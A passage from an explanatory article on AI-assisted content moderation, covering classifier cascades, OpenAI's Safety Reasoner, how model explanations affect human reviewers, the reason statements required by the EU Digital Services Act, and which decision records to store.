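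*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) measures a cascade of this kind, in which the first stage is a low-compute probe that reads a model's activations. In one version, the system passes a query to a larger language model whenever the probe's score falls within a certain distance of its cut-off. Widening this band sends more queries to the larger model and uses more compute.

The error rate was lowest when the cascade passed only some queries to the larger classifier, and it rose as the cascade passed on more. The probe may have been more reliable than the larger classifier on queries where the probe was confident. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, so the exact best point is uncertain. The test compares a probe with a larger classifier, so it supports cascades in general more than it supports written reasoning.

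When the small classifier is confident but wrong, the reasoning model never reviews its decision. OpenAI addresses this by using small, high-recall classifiers to select everything that seems related to a subject such as biology or self-harm. Its Safety Reasoner then applies the detailed policy to that content. The errors from the two stages still add up. If the small classifier forwards 95% of violations and the reasoning model identifies 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%.

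OpenAI also runs Safety Reasoner in the background in some cases, so that users don't have to wait, and steps in afterwards if the model detects unsafe content. This works better for a post that a platform can take down than for instructions that a user can copy in seconds. Even with content selected in advance, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

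AdaGuard makes the same choice within one model, rule by rule. Across all its tests, the adaptive mode scored only one F1 point higher than direct verdicts and took almost three times as long.

*AdaGuard*'s results by difficulty support the idea better. Capital One classed cases as hard or easy by how much three other models' verdicts agreed. Before reinforcement learning, turning on reasoning raised the main model's F1 by 7 to 9 points on hard cases but barely changed it on easy ones. An operator building a cascade can run a similar test by sending a sample of posts to several cheap models and checking whether reasoning helps most where their verdicts differ.

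### Finding unclear rules

Some uses of a trace don't depend on whether it caused the verdict. OpenAI suggests that developers read the traces and revise their policies accordingly. Suppose half of the traces for the rent post treat "this building" as a sign of a real plan and the other half don't. The forum's policy doesn't specify whether naming a place counts, so its staff could add a sentence specifying this.

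They can then test the new wording by running the model again on posts that experts have labelled. If the model's labels improve and its verdicts on other posts stay correct, the change was worthwhile, even if the original traces were post-hoc rationales. The mousetrap explanation could also help, because its vagueness suggests that the shop should say whether household traps are hunting tools.

### Helping a reviewer without misleading one

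*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends automating easy cases and giving human reviewers good reasons for the hard ones. For example, a model can point reviewers to the relevant clauses so they don't have to search a long rulebook. This probably saves time, but it doesn't necessarily make their decisions more accurate.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested how explanations affect people who answer questions with a language model's help. When the model was right and gave no sources, an explanation raised participants' accuracy to 78.2%. When the model was wrong, an explanation lowered their accuracy to 17.2%. Participants also found both correct and incorrect answers more satisfying and reliable when they came with an explanation.

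These people weren't trained moderators applying a written policy, so the effect on professional reviewers could be smaller. It is still a serious concern because platforms rely on reviewers to catch the model's mistakes. A reviewer who reads a fluent argument in the trace that the rent post is a real threat may be less likely to notice the exemption.

A platform can measure this with its own staff. *ComplLLM* (2026) describes a suitable study in which participants judge whether the last reply in each of 28 conversations is toxic. Every participant works under four conditions, including one with the model's prediction but no explanation and one with short hints meant to help people catch labelling errors. A moderation team could compare no assistance, the verdict alone, and the verdict with its trace. The team should include many wrong verdicts and report the results on them separately, since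 an average over mostly correct verdicts would hide the harm.

Until a team has such results, it could show reviewers the relevant rule, its exceptions and the quoted passage first, and reveal the model's conclusion only after they have made their own decision. This takes reviewers more time, so it may be practical only for hard cases and appeals.

### Giving reasons to users in the European Union

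Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to give reasons when they remove or demote a post, stop payments, or suspend an account because the content is illegal or breaks their terms. There are a few exceptions, including one for deceptive commercial content posted in high volume.

The statement must describe the restriction and the facts and circumstances the company relied on. It must disclose any use of automated means, identify the law or term at issue, explain why the content falls under it, and tell the user how to challenge the decision. It must also be as precise as reasonably possible, so that the user can challenge the decision effectively.

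The article doesn't require companies to hand over a model's reasoning trace. For the post that gave a landlord's address, a platform could tell the user that it removed the post, that the post contains "14 Elm Street", and that its privacy rule bans publishing a private person's home address without consent. It could add that an automated system found the post, and explain how to appeal. The user can check nearly all of this against the post and the rules, without knowing how the model works internally.

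Once a trace has passed the grounding checks described earlier, it can help the platform draft such a statement. If the model wrote its explanation only after an automatic removal, the platform will find it harder to show that it relied on a particular fact. It can be more confident about the reasons when a person has applied the rule and adopted those reasons, or when tests show that the model's verdicts depend on facts of that kind.

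Article 20 of the same law requires online platforms, apart from most small ones, to handle complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. In an appeal, the original trace is useful mainly for showing what the model missed. If the user who wrote the rent post says it was a joke, a reviewer can check the trace to see whether the model considered the exemption. The reviewer should then apply the policy again from scratch, because a persuasive trace doesn't make the original decision correct.

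### What to store

A reviewer can reconstruct the decision on a flagged post only if the platform has kept the content as it stood, any account details the model received, the versions of the policy and the model, the score, the cut-off and the verdict. If the model writes a trace, the platform should store it when the model writes it. Asking the model again later could produce a different explanation, and if the policy has changed since, that explanation may cite a rule that didn't exist when the platform removed the post.

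Storage is rarely a good reason to discard traces. A 300-token trace takes one to two kilobytes, so a million of them would fit on an ordinary memory stick. The posts and account details are more sensitive, and a platform may have to delete them after a set period.

The record should also state whether the explanation came before the verdict, after it, or from another model. A later reader can't tell from the text, since all three kinds may read the same.
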